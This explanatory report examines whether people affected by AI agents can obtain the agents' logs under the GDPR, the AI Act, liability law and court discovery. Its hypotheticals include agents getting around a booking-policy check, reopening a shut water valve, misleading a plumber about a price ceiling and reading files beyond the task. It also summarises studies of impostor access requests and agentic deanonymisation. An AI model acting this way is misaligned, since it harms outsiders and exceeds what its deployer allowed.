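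In the case of entry 6, the applicant may need the log to prove that they are entitled to an explanation. The right to know the logic applies at least to solely automated decisions, and the landlord will reply that a human approved this one. The best evidence against that is the four seconds the approval took, but the landlord can argue that the timing concerns the landlord's own conduct and isn't the applicant's data. A regulator can solve this by demanding the entry, but the applicant alone may not be able to.

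### The Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola have tested these rights hardest, by suing in the Netherlands. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three rulings on 4 April 2023. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the three cases concerned four drivers whom Uber had removed from its app, six who wanted their data from Uber, and three who wanted theirs from Ola. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers get their data, brought the appeal in support of members of a drivers' union and a driver based in Portugal.

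The drivers wanted to know how software assigned work and set their pay. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of one Uber ruling, lists requests about the systems that match drivers with passengers and set fares in advance, and about how average ratings are calculated. Uber had answered with a general description in a PDF. In the Ola case, WageIndicator reports, drivers asked about a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile". The court ruled that both companies had wrongly rejected the requests, and that people must get enough information to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it.

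Several of the companies' practices met the legal test for automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices and deactivating accounts. The Ola ruling also required human involvement to be meaningful and not just a token act. The companies argued that disclosure would weaken their security and expose trade secrets, but the court rejected this, as Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* reports. (Despite that headline, the rulings were about data, not employment status.)

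Winning in court did not get the drivers their data straight away. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that in October 2023 a court found Uber still hadn't complied with the April decision on two dismissed drivers, and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance. A single driver without the support of a union or non-profit would have struggled to get that far. The cases are strong evidence that courts will enforce access to algorithmic decisions, but weaker evidence that ordinary people can obtain it.

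### Requests in bad faith, and the plan to change the law

Some people use the right of access to make money. In 2023 TC, a man in Austria, signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Germany. He sent it an access request thirteen days later, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release *A request for access to one's own personal data may be considered* (2026). The optician refused, and TC demanded compensation. The optician then went to court, arguing that he made a practice of signing up, requesting his data and claiming damages.

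The GDPR lets controllers refuse "excessive" requests, and gives repetition as an example. In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), the Court of Justice of the EU held that even a first request can be excessive if the controller proves that the person had an abusive intention, such as artificially creating the conditions for a compensation claim. A public record of many requests followed by many claims can count as evidence of such an intention. The case then went back to the local court in Arnsberg, which had to decide whether TC had behaved this way.

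The same ruling helps people who make honest requests. Controllers may use such a refusal only in exceptional cases, as the Court of Justice of the EU's *Monthly case law digest March 2026* (2026) explains, and they have to prove that it is justified. People can also claim compensation for a wrongful refusal alone, including for uncertainty about whether someone is using their data. They have to show that they suffered the harm and that their own conduct wasn't its main cause. TC will find that difficult if he gave the optician his details in order to claim compensation.

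The rental applicant also has an ulterior motive, because they want the flat. Under *Brillen Rottler*, that shouldn't matter. They want to check whether the landlord's data is correct, which is the purpose of the right of access, and hoping to benefit from a correction is different from inventing a grievance.

The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus on data, a package of amendments that includes changes to the GDPR, would let controllers refuse a request or charge for it when people abuse their rights for purposes other than protecting their data, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The EU's data protection authorities welcomed a clearer rule but want it to depend on abusive intention. The difference matters to people affected by agents because few of them care about data protection for its own sake; they want something else, such as a driver's account restored or a job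 interview. If a purpose like that were enough to make a request abusive, controllers could easily refuse the most deserving requests.

The campaign network EDRi (2026) objects that companies could refuse, delay or charge for access by claiming abuse or presuming that the person already has the information. It also warns that the proposal turns the ban on automated decisions into a permission with conditions. Turki (2026) reports in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded the proposal weakens workers' data rights. Companies have a real complaint about people like TC, but the Court had already given them a defence when the Council and Parliament were debating a broader one.

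An early draft from the Council, which represents the member states, dropped the changes to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position keeps the existing definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A narrower definition could have excluded many log entries from the right of access. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Parliament and Council still have to negotiate a common text, so Article 15 and the *Brillen Rottler* test apply unchanged for now.

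### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR gives people access to their personal data but does not require anyone to create a log. The EU's AI Act partly does so for "high-risk" systems, which include those that choose job applicants, score people's credit or decide on public benefits. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers. Deployers must also tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

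None of these articles lets the people affected read the log. Under the Act, the log is meant to identify risks and help companies and regulators monitor the system. An affected person would still have to make an access request under the GDPR, but the request would have a better chance of turning something up. Six months can leave little time for that request. If a recruiter's agent screens someone out in January and the rejection arrives in May, the recruiter could lawfully delete the log in July, unless another law requires keeping it longer.

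Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output the right to have the deployer explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It doesn't give them a right to a copy of the record. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so the right still applies if a human quickly approved it.

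Most of these rules do not apply yet. A separate amendment to the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported that month. Logging and retention now become compulsory on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It is in a different chapter, which began to apply in August 2026, but it depends on high-risk categories whose rules are still postponed. A rejected job applicant could try to rely on it now, but would probably face a dispute over whether it applies.

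Choosing a tenant for a private flat isn't on the high-risk list. If the screening company scored applicants' creditworthiness, its software could be covered, but the landlord's agent probably wouldn't be. The rental applicant would have to rely on the GDPR alone.

### How requests fare in practice

Controllers often answer access requests badly or not at all. For *How Do App Vendors Respond to Subject Access Requests?* (2020), Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann posed as ordinary users and sent requests to the vendors of 225 mobile apps popular in Germany, in three rounds between 2015 and 2019. Depending on the round, 19% to 26% of the vendors were unreachable or didn't reply, and 15% to 53% fulfilled the request. Compliance fell between the start of the GDPR and the last round. Between 7% and 13% of responses contained deceptive or misleading statements.

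Those results are several years old and concern apps, whose makers range from large firms to hobbyists. But the researchers had used the apps themselves, so they knew roughly what data a full answer should contain. The recipient of an agent's email, or someone a recruiter's agent passed over, usually has nothing to compare the answer with.

AI has made access requests much easier to write. Judge-Raza and Parsons (2026), in *AI-Generated Data Subject Access Requests*, say that organisations report a meaningful rise in the number and complexity of requests, but give no figures. The extra requests raise organisations' costs, but they are a success for the law only when they come from people who previously wouldn't have dared to ask, rather than from people using software to be a nuisance. It would be useful to know how many come from each group.

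Britain has its own version of the GDPR, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published the guidance *Subject access requests generated by artificial intelligence* on 11 November 2026. The ICO tells organisations that a request is valid however the person drafted it, even if it cites the wrong country's law or a case that doesn't exist, as long as the person is clearly asking for their personal information. Organisations can ask what an unclear request means, and should check a person's identity if they have doubts about it, because impostors also make access requests.

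The ICO notes that AI-drafted requests often ask for metadata, such as records of when somebody opened a file, and regards much of it as of limited value. Agent logs consist largely of this kind of metadata. Judge-Raza and Parsons explain that file access times can be personal data under the guidance, but that organisations don't have to search every technical log. They need only make a reasonable and proportionate search, and should be able to justify where they looked.

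How much that protects outsiders depends on how the deployer stores its records. A landlord who gives each letting decision a case number can find the agent's entries for one applicant in seconds. But if they are spread across a model provider, an email system and a database under different identifiers, the landlord can fairly say that a full search would be disproportionate. A deployer that expects unwelcome requests therefore has some reason to keep its logs untidy. The law could weaken that incentive by requiring deployers of agents that make important decisions to organise their records by affected person.

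### Health records that show who opened them

Some health systems let patients see a log without making a request. Estonia's national patient portal shows people which professionals have opened their records. Denmark's health portal has a similar log, and Norwegians can check who has looked at their national summary care record. In Sweden, patients can ask a care provider which unit opened their record and when. The Court of Justice later reached roughly the same compromise in *Pankki S*, where it held that people can learn about the access to their data but not necessarily which individual was responsible.

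*I v. Finland* (2008) shows what can happen without such a log. A nurse with HIV suspected that colleagues had read her records at the hospital where she worked and received treatment. The hospital's system listed only the five most recent look-ups, by department rather than by person, and deleted even that once the file returned to the archive. Finnish courts rejected her claim because she couldn't prove that anyone had looked. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, ruled that Finland had violated her right to respect for private life. The court thought it unfair to make her prove something that only the hospital's missing records could have shown.

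The same reasoning would support a duty to keep agents' logs. Letting patients see the log may also deter snooping, because employees know that a patient could see they had opened the record. Judging how well this works would require knowing how many people query an entry and how many queries uncover misuse. Counts of visits to a health portal are a poor substitute, since most people go there for test results and prescriptions.

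The United States considered a similar right and gave it up. In May 2011, the Department of Health and Human Services proposed giving patients a right to an "access report" listing each time someone had opened their electronic records in the previous three years, with the date, the time and, where available, the person's name and what they did. Hospitals objected that their systems weren't built to combine this information, that a single stay could generate a very long list, and that naming staff could expose them to harassment. They also doubted that many patients would want the report. In December 2018, the department announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal.

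The objection about long lists applies even more to agents. A nurse may open a file twice in a shift, whereas an agent may reread the same document at every step of a task and leave forty entries for one decision. A readable log would have to group these into entries such as "opened your screening report to assess your application, 09:03 to 09:04". The objection about staff privacy is weaker for agents, because most entries would name software.

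A newer American dispute is about access to the recording behind a medical note. In March 2026 an automated medical scribe, software that listens to an appointment to help document it, was running during Gail Renee Raphael's last telehealth visit with her primary care doctor. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* reported in September that her attempt to get the recording set off an unusual legal fight. Federal health privacy rules generally entitle patients to the records that providers use to make decisions about them. A clinic could regard a recording as a temporary input to the doctor's note, while a patient could regard it as the only reliable evidence of what the doctor said. The same argument could arise over any agent that summarizes a conversation and then acts on the summary, because the person affected needs the original to prove that the summary is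 wrong.

### Who has no right to ask

The GDPR protects human beings, whom it calls natural persons. The plumber qualifies if he trades under his own name, and could ask for the landlord's notes about him. He might even claim entry 9, where the agent decided to tell him that $420 was the most the landlord could pay. He would argue that its purpose was to reduce what he earned, and the landlord would reply that it reveals a private bargaining position. A national plumbing chain in the same negotiation would have no right to any of these records. Companies that want an agent's records have to negotiate for them in a contract or get them through a lawsuit.

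The law also exempts people who use data for purely personal or household purposes. A landlord letting a flat for money is not exempt. Someone whose personal agent haggles over a second-hand bicycle or sends an embarrassing email to a neighbour may well be, and would then not have to answer the other person's request. As more people use agents for private errands, this exemption will cover more dealings with strangers.

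An agent can also harm people without recording any personal data about them. If a reseller's agent booked every table at a popular restaurant for a month, the log would contain the bookings, the payments and perhaps a policy check that the agent got around. It would contain nothing about the people who couldn't get a table, because the agent had no information about them. They were affected, but they would have no personal data to request under Article 15. If the restaurant is a company, it couldn't use Article 15 either and would need another way to get the log.

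## Disclosure after an accident, a data breach or a lawsuit

If a reseller's agent left a restaurant with empty tables, the restaurant could sue the reseller and ask the court for the agent's log. Many disclosure rules similarly keep records closed until someone suffers harm or can plausibly claim to have suffered it. The most specific of these rules concern cars, and Germany has one for cars that partly drive themselves.

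### Who was driving

Section 63a of Germany's Road Traffic Act, which dates from 2017, applies to cars that can take over the driving but need a person ready to take it back. The car must store the time and its satellite position whenever control passes between the driver and the software, the software asks the driver to take over, or the system develops a fault. The section doesn't require the car to store its speed, video or anything about the passengers.

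These few entries show who was in control. Under the Act, as reproduced by the legal database juris, a person who switches on the automated function still counts as the driver while the software steers, but may turn their attention from the road as long as they stay ready to take over. A driver who hit a cyclist after ignoring a request to take over is therefore in a much worse position than one who got no warning.

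The car's keeper, usually its owner or the person leasing it, is responsible for sharing the data. If the car was involved in an accident that hurt someone or damaged property, the keeper must arrange for a third party to receive the data when they need it to pursue, settle or defend a legal claim over the accident. The keeper has to share only what the claim requires. The third party doesn't have to show that the software failed or get a court order first. The data must be deleted after six months, or after three years if there was an accident.

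The cyclist may not need the data to get compensation. According to a 2026 research paper for the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, the keeper's liability doesn't depend on fault, but the driver's does. So the stored data mostly affects whether someone besides the keeper has to pay. A person harmed by an office agent usually has no such automatic claim against the deployer, and so needs the record more than the cyclist does.

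A similar rule for agents could require a record of every handover between the software and a human. In the landlord's log, that would be entry 6, the four-second approval. Such a record would omit passwords, price limits and rivals' incomes, but also the stranger's eviction filing. Germany's 2021 rule for driverless vehicles requires something closer to a full action log. It covers thirteen kinds of data, including speed, software state and outside commands, and people with accident claims can demand this information from the keeper too.

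Many cars contain an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of data around a crash. The U.S. Congress' *Driver Privacy Act of 2015* (2015) made this data the property of the car's owner, or of the lessee if the car is leased. Under the enacted text in the US Code, published by GPO (2015), the government's printer, others can retrieve the data if a court or another competent authority allows it, or if the owner or lessee consents in writing, electronically or in recorded audio. The text also allows retrieval for federal safety investigations, emergency medical care and traffic safety research.

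An American cyclist therefore has to ask the person they blame for permission or go to court, whereas a German cyclist can rely on a duty to disclose. Hirst Applegate, a Wyoming law firm, points out that the Act requires the consent of "an owner", who need not have owned the car at the time of the crash. An insurer that pays out on a wrecked car and takes it over could plausibly give itself permission, which the cyclist cannot do.

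Without the American rule, insurers and the police might collect driving data for purposes unrelated to a crash. The German rule largely addresses this legitimate concern by allowing very little data to be stored and giving outsiders access only for accident claims. If lawmakers treated an AI agent's log as the landlord's property, the landlord could refuse every request until somebody sued.

### The EU's product liability rules

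The EU is about to apply a disclosure rule to software generally. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it expressly counts software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. As corrected in May 2026, the directive covers products that reach the EU market or enter service after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones. An agent already on sale can come under the new rules if an update modifies it substantially, for example by giving it an unforeseen new purpose that makes it more dangerous.

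Suppose the landlord's agent can also control a smart water valve. While the bathroom leak awaits repair, the agent reopens the valve overnight and floods the neighbour's living room. The neighbour sues the agent's manufacturer, and Articles 9 and 10 of the directive work as follows:

1. The neighbour presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. Photographs of the ceiling, the plumber's statement that he shut the valve at five, and a meter reading that shows water flowing from two in the morning should be enough. None of this requires the log.
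2. The court orders the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, but only as much as is necessary and proportionate. That would include the valve commands and perhaps the instructions behind them, but not the screening reports on rental applicants.
3. The court considers the interests of everyone concerned, including third parties, and can protect trade secrets.
4. If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the agent was defective. The manufacturer can still try to prove otherwise.

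According to the EU directive's preamble, protecting trade secrets could mean redacting documents or limiting hearings to a few people, and courts should prevent unfocused searches through a company's files. But a defendant may have to create a new document by compiling or sorting its evidence, and the court can require that document to be easy to understand. The neighbour could therefore get a readable timeline of what happened to the valve instead of four hundred raw tool calls.

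Even if a court presumes that the product was defective, the neighbour still has to prove the damage and, in principle, that the defect caused it. But courts also presume the causal link if the damage is of a kind that the defect typically produces. And if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the neighbour need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and wouldn't have to explain how the AI model works.

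Missing logs can also count against a manufacturer. According to the preamble, courts should presume that a product is defective if it lacks the logging capability that EU or national law requires. This makes selling an agent that keeps no records riskier, which weakens the incentive to avoid logging described in the model of defensive record-keeping. But the presumption applies only where another law requires logging, and the AI Act requires it only for high-risk systems.

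A bigger problem is that the manufacturer may delete the log before the neighbour sues. The neighbour has three years to sue, counted from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a manufacturer that lawfully deleted its log after the AI Act's six-month minimum has nothing to disclose. Germany avoids this problem for car data by extending the retention period after an accident. A similar rule for agents would add little to storage costs, because it would apply only to the few logs that somebody may need for a claim.

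The neighbour's claim is against the manufacturer, but if the agent runs on the landlord's laptop, the landlord may also have the only copy of the log. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties, such as the landlord, to national law. This gap matters less when a company develops an agent for its own use, because the company then counts as the manufacturer.

The directive compensates only certain kinds of loss, and only when individuals suffer them. An insurer that has paid the victim, or a body acting for several victims, can also bring the claim.

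| What the agent did | Could the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| Flooded the neighbour's living room | Yes |
| Caused an injury, including medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Deleted the neighbour's family photographs | Yes, if national law compensates the resulting loss |
| Damaged a van that the plumber uses for work and family trips | Yes, because the van isn't used only for work |
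| Deleted the plumber's customer records | No, because they are professional data |
| Got the plumber to accept a lower price | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Turned down the rental applicant | No, for the same reason |
| Left a restaurant's tables empty | No, for the same reason |

The last three are probably more typical of the harm agents do to outsiders than the flood is. Most agents send messages, buy things and sort people, so the harm they cause will often be a lost opportunity or a worse deal. The directive doesn't prevent people from suing over such losses under other laws, but its disclosure rules don't apply to those lawsuits.

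The AI Liability Directive, a companion law that the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled part of this gap. A draft from the Council of the EU describes it as setting common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for claims that someone's fault led an AI system to cause damage. Under the Commission's proposal, a court could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose or preserve evidence about it. People could have applied before suing if the company had refused their request for evidence and they could show that their claim was plausible. If a company defied such an order in a damages case, the court would have presumed that it had breached its duty of care.

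That proposal was open to companies as well as individuals and covered any loss that national law compensates, so someone who suspected a hiring system of discrimination could have used it to decide whether to sue. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The rental applicant lost little from the withdrawal, because choosing tenants isn't a high-risk use under the AI Act. The loss was much greater for a rejected job applicant, since evidence about a hiring system is most useful before a person decides to sue. Job applicants now have to rely on national rules of procedure, which differ greatly between member states.

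### Twenty million conversations

In American lawsuits, each side must generally hand over relevant material to the other, a process called discovery. The New York Times and other news organisations used discovery to get 20 million ChatGPT conversations in their copyright suit against OpenAI. Most of these conversations don't record an agent's actions, but the dispute shows how a court might handle a demand for agent logs.

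In May 2024 the publishers asked for chats related to their content, to look for copied articles. In a brief to the court, OpenAI (2025) said it compresses old conversations and couldn't search them without unpacking every one, so the two sides negotiated over a sample. The publishers first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and eventually agreed to the 20 million OpenAI had offered.

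OpenAI and the publishers still disagreed about who would search the sample. OpenAI wanted to search it for passages that matched the publishers' work, hand over only the conversations containing them, and use automated labels to describe what people used the rest for. In October 2025 the publishers asked for all 20 million conversations, although they had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of them (200 to 1,200) would be relevant.

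In November, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations after removing identifying details, and in December she refused to reconsider. She found that even conversations with no copied text were relevant, because OpenAI's defence relies partly on the many other ways people use ChatGPT. She also pointed to an earlier case in which Anthropic had to produce a sample of five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered its whole sample voluntarily. Wang later ordered OpenAI to give the same conversations to a group of authors who were also suing.

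OpenAI called this "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by a federal district court. It objected mainly that the people who wrote the chats had no part in the lawsuit and no chance to object. Removing names, contact details and identifying numbers would still leave medical details, personal finances and business plans in the text. OpenAI also pointed out that after AOL released the search queries of 650,000 supposedly anonymous users in 2006, two New York Times reporters identified one of them. And it complained that the court had let the Times withhold its own chat logs as private.

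District Judge Sidney Stein upheld both orders on 5 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Stein accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests, but thought three safeguards protected them well enough: cutting the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and a protective order restricting what the recipients could do with the material. OpenAI had relied on a case in which an appeals court blocked the wholesale release of wiretapped calls. Stein said that case was different because ChatGPT users had "voluntarily submitted" their conversations to OpenAI.

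The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the courts also rejected OpenAI's proposal to search for relevant conversations first. In Stein's view, no rule required Wang to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

His point about voluntary submission is weak even for chatbots, because people type in details about friends, patients and colleagues who submitted nothing. It would be weaker still for agents. The landlord's agent got the rival applicant's income from a screening company, and the rival may not know that the agent exists. Removing identifying details would also do more damage to an action log than to a chat log. A chat about copyright can still be useful without names, but a log entry stripped of names, addresses and exact times may be impossible to match to the event in dispute.

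The logs contained little copying by OpenAI's measure. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 cases of verbatim reproduction in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found similarly tiny rates. Microsoft, another defendant, turned over 8.2 million conversations with its Copilot assistant. Abu-Fadel's *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (2026) reports that 59,545 of those, about 0.7%, had at least 16 words in common with the publishers' news content.

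The two figures show how much a result can depend on the definition of copying, but they come from different products and tests, so they aren't evidence that Copilot copies more. A publisher who received only OpenAI's total couldn't try a different definition, which is a reason to give the other side more than a summary. But a neutral expert could have run both sides' searches on the full sample and released only the matching conversations. The publishers could then have tested OpenAI's figures while nearly all users' conversations stayed private. This seems a better model for agent logs than handing over everything.

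Even with an order this broad, the publishers depended on what OpenAI told them about its records. In July 2026 they asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of hiding evidence. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, they accuse the company of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search for their content. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that the publishers rely on an OpenAI employee's testimony, which they say contradicts the company's earlier statements. These are allegations from one side of the lawsuit. An ordinary claimant would probably never have reached the stage of questioning an employee under oath.

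### Telling people that an agent read their data

On 9 November 2026, the Washington State attorney general's office recommended that lawmakers require organisations using AI to tell residents if an AI agent gains access to their personal information without authorisation, according to Law360's *Wash. AG Proposes Notice Rule On AI Personal Data Access*. The duty would apply whether or not anyone sued. The legislature next meets in January 2027.

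The proposal appeared in an annual report on data breaches. *AG's annual Data Breach Report recommends stronger protections for Washingtonians' personal information*, from the Washington State Attorney General's Office, says that organisations reported 197 breaches over the year and sent residents more than 3.5 million notices. KIRO 7's *Data breaches hit Washington 197 times in latest attorney general report* (2026) attributes 139 of the breaches to cyberattacks. Most of these breaches therefore involved intruders, and it isn't obvious that an organisation has to send a notice when its own software opens the wrong files.

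An existing exception makes this less clear. The state's breach law for public agencies, in a 2024 copy from the Washington State Legislature, exempts good-faith acquisition of data by an "employee or agent" for the agency's purposes, unless someone then misuses or discloses the data. The drafters presumably meant a person or a contractor, but an agency could argue that its AI agent qualifies too. The attorney general's proposal would be a chance to settle whether the exception covers AI agents.

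Lawmakers would also have to define "authorisation". Suppose a letting company asks its agent to compare two applicants and gives it a password that opens 300 tenants' files. The agent reads 40 of them, including the two applicants'. Nobody gets a notice if authorisation means having a valid password, but the other 38 people do if it means needing the file for the task. The second definition fits the purpose of the proposal better, but a company could send accurate notices only if it knew which files its agent opened and why. The law would therefore also have to require companies to log the data their agents read.

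Breach notices often contain too little to act on. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* counted 1,969 breaches in notifications that state agencies and the federal health department published in the first half of 2026. For one in three, the public record didn't include the cause. A letter that told a tenant only that "an AI agent accessed your information" would worry the tenant without helping much. A useful letter would state which file the agent read, when, for what task, and whether it sent the contents anywhere.

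Such laws can miss cases like the neighbour's misdirected letter. Washington's law for public agencies defines personal information mainly as a name combined with something like a social security number, driver's licence number or bank account number. A letter containing only the applicant's name and a refusal doesn't meet that definition, so even a public housing agency that sent it to the wrong person wouldn't have to tell the applicant under this law.

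### Which harms get a log opened

Allowing disclosure only after harm greatly reduces the number of people who can ask for a log. A letting company with 200 applicants for a flat might face dozens of requests if every applicant could make one, but perhaps only one lawsuit. A judge can also do things that neither side would trust the other to do, such as reading the whole log in private, releasing six lines of it and punishing anyone who misuses them. But as the 20 million conversations show, judges can strike a balance that is bad for people who aren't part of the case, at least from those people's point of view.

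Most of the losses agents cause are far too small to justify a lawsuit. The plumber lost at most $120, which would pay for 24 minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. If an agent misled 10,000 tradespeople in the same way, their combined loss could reach $1.2 million, but none would have good reason to sue alone. A class action or a regulator's investigation could deal with the losses together, but someone would first have to notice the pattern.

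Court procedure is also slow. The publishers waited about 20 months from their first request for logs to Stein's ruling, even with experienced lawyers and plenty of money. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that in November 2026, nearly three years after the Times sued, the court was still receiving arguments on the main question of fair use. The rental applicant had only a few days, and damages years later wouldn't get them the flat.

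People can most easily show plausible harm when there is evidence of it outside the log. The cyclist has a broken leg and the neighbour has a wet ceiling, so both can make a credible claim without seeing any records. The applicant has only a letter that gives no reason, so they would need the log to show that their claim is plausible. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive wouldn't have solved this problem, because it also required a plausible claim. Decision subjects therefore still need an adverse-action notice first, then access to court-ordered disclosure if the reasons in the notice look wrong.

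People who don't know that an agent acted can't ask for its logs. If a purchasing agent drops a tradesperson from a list of suppliers without telling them, they notice only that they have less work that month. A rule requiring disclosure after an accident wouldn't help them, and they can't sue without knowing whom to sue. The Washington proposal would help some people in this position, but only those whose personal data an agent read without permission. If the agent was allowed to read the supplier list but made a mistake, the tradesperson still wouldn't be told.

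## Tests of what disclosure costs in privacy and security

A wider right to see agents' logs would help more people with a genuine complaint, but it would also give some records to people who could misuse them. Researchers have measured several of these privacy and security risks, mostly using material that resembles agent logs rather than logs from deployed agents. The risks often depend on whether an extract or a full trace is disclosed.

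### Impostors

The simplest way to abuse a right of access is to claim to be someone else. Pavur and Knerr (2019) tested this in *GDPArrrrr*. With Casey Knerr's consent, James Pavur sent GDPR access requests in her name to about 150 organisations from a new email account. He started with only her name, email addresses and phone numbers, but he could use whatever he learned from one organisation to convince the next.

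Just over half of the organisations held data about Knerr. Around a quarter of those, or roughly 20, sent it without checking who was asking. (Inside Privacy's *New Research Exposes Perils of Bogus Access Requests Under GDPR* reports 24% of all the companies surveyed, which would be nearly twice as many.) Another 15% or so asked for proof of identity that an impostor could easily steal or forge, and about 40% asked for stronger proof. A few misread the request and deleted her account.

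The data included her Social Security number and a record of several years of train journeys. A security company she had never heard of sent passwords exposed in earlier breaches, which still worked on at least ten accounts, including an online bank. Even a reply with no data could reveal whether she used a service. About two-thirds of the organisations that answered disclosed this, including dating sites. Impostors are therefore a risk with a bare receipt as well as with an extract.

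The most common strong check was to make the person log in or write from the email address already on file. Staff didn't always enforce their checks. A large gaming company released the data after Pavur said he had forgotten the password, and a British rail operator accepted a postmarked envelope instead of a copy of a passport. The study covered one victim and an informally chosen set of organisations, so its percentages are rough. It also tested a fairly weak form of impersonation, with no forged documents.

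Later tests found the same weakness. In *GDPR* (2020), 19 organisations released an account holder's data without further checks, while ten required a message from the original email address. One organisation changed the account's login to the impostor's address.

*Revisiting Identification Issues in GDPR ‘Right Of Access’ Policies* (Di Martino, Meers and colleagues, 2022) examines whether warning organisations helps. In 2019, Di Martino's team had tricked 15 of 41 organisations into releasing data and told them how to prevent it. Two years later, the researchers tried 40 of the same organisations again and succeeded with 17. Eight of the original 15 failed again, along with six that had passed the first time and three that hadn't replied. The second test used registered letters instead of emails, so the increase doesn't prove that checks had got worse, but the warnings clearly hadn't solved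 the problem.

Copies of identity cards gave little protection, because the researchers could alter a photocopy. One company's data protection officer admitted having no tools to check whether a copy was genuine. Two officers said their regulator had first recommended such copies and later dropped the advice. Di Martino and colleagues recommend that an organisation verify people by login if they have an account, and otherwise by a code sent to an email address or phone number it already has.

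It is much less clear how often anyone tries this outside an experiment. Only one of the three officers interviewed described real cases, including one in which a divorced person tried to get a former partner's data. An ex-partner is a worrying impostor because they may know the answers to security questions and have access to the victim's phone.

The landlord could protect the rental applicant fairly easily by sending any extract to the email address on the application. A reference number printed in the refusal letter would be a worse check, because the neighbour received the same letter. A recruiter would find it harder to protect the 4,980 people whose profiles its agent passed over. It may have no confirmed address for any of them, and would have to collect more personal data to find out who was asking.

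Honest deployers can also send data to the wrong person. *The Security Implications of Data Subject Rights* (2019) mentions a reported case in which the response to one person's access request included another requester's data. An identity check wouldn't have prevented that, so somebody has to read the extract before it goes out.

### Removing names from a log

Judge Stein relied partly on the removal of identifying details when he upheld the order for 20 million ChatGPT conversations. Recent tests suggest that removing these details protects people much less than it once did, because an AI agent can search the web for the remaining details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) linked six of 24 anonymised interviews with scientists to particular publications, using widely available tools. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026)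 identified people behind pseudonymous online profiles, and reports that its agent did what would take a human investigator hours.

Those studies interviewed real people, so the researchers couldn't always confirm who an interviewee was. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, avoided this problem by writing 822 artificial interviews based on public facts about real people, then removing direct identifiers. Their five best combinations of model and settings named the right person 47% to 48% of the time. Six combinations were right 89% to 97% of the time when they expressed high confidence, so an attacker could tell which names to trust. All the people had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work, so someone with a smaller public profile would probably be harder to identify.

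Wen and Li then tested ways of protecting 143 interviews that at least one combination had already cracked. The table gives averages for 12 combinations.

| Change to the interview | Share of characters changed | People identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Software masks names, places and similar terms | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Most revealing phrases reworded | 0.91% | 48.4% |
| Names masked, then text reworded | 1.50% | 45.9% |
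| Most revealing phrases removed | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Identifying details replaced with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

Even with names masked, at least one combination identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. A determined attacker can try several combinations, so the average understates the risk. Telling the model to respect privacy lowered the average to 21.6%, but whoever releases a log cannot control an attacker's instructions.

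Replacing details with invented ones worked best on average, but it would ruin a log as evidence. The applicant can't dispute an eviction filing if the landlord has replaced its date and address. Rewording messages is also a poor choice, because the plumber's complaint depends on the exact words "the most the landlord can pay". Removing revealing phrases suits a log better, since the reader can see where the gaps are, and cryptographic redaction could show that nothing else has changed.

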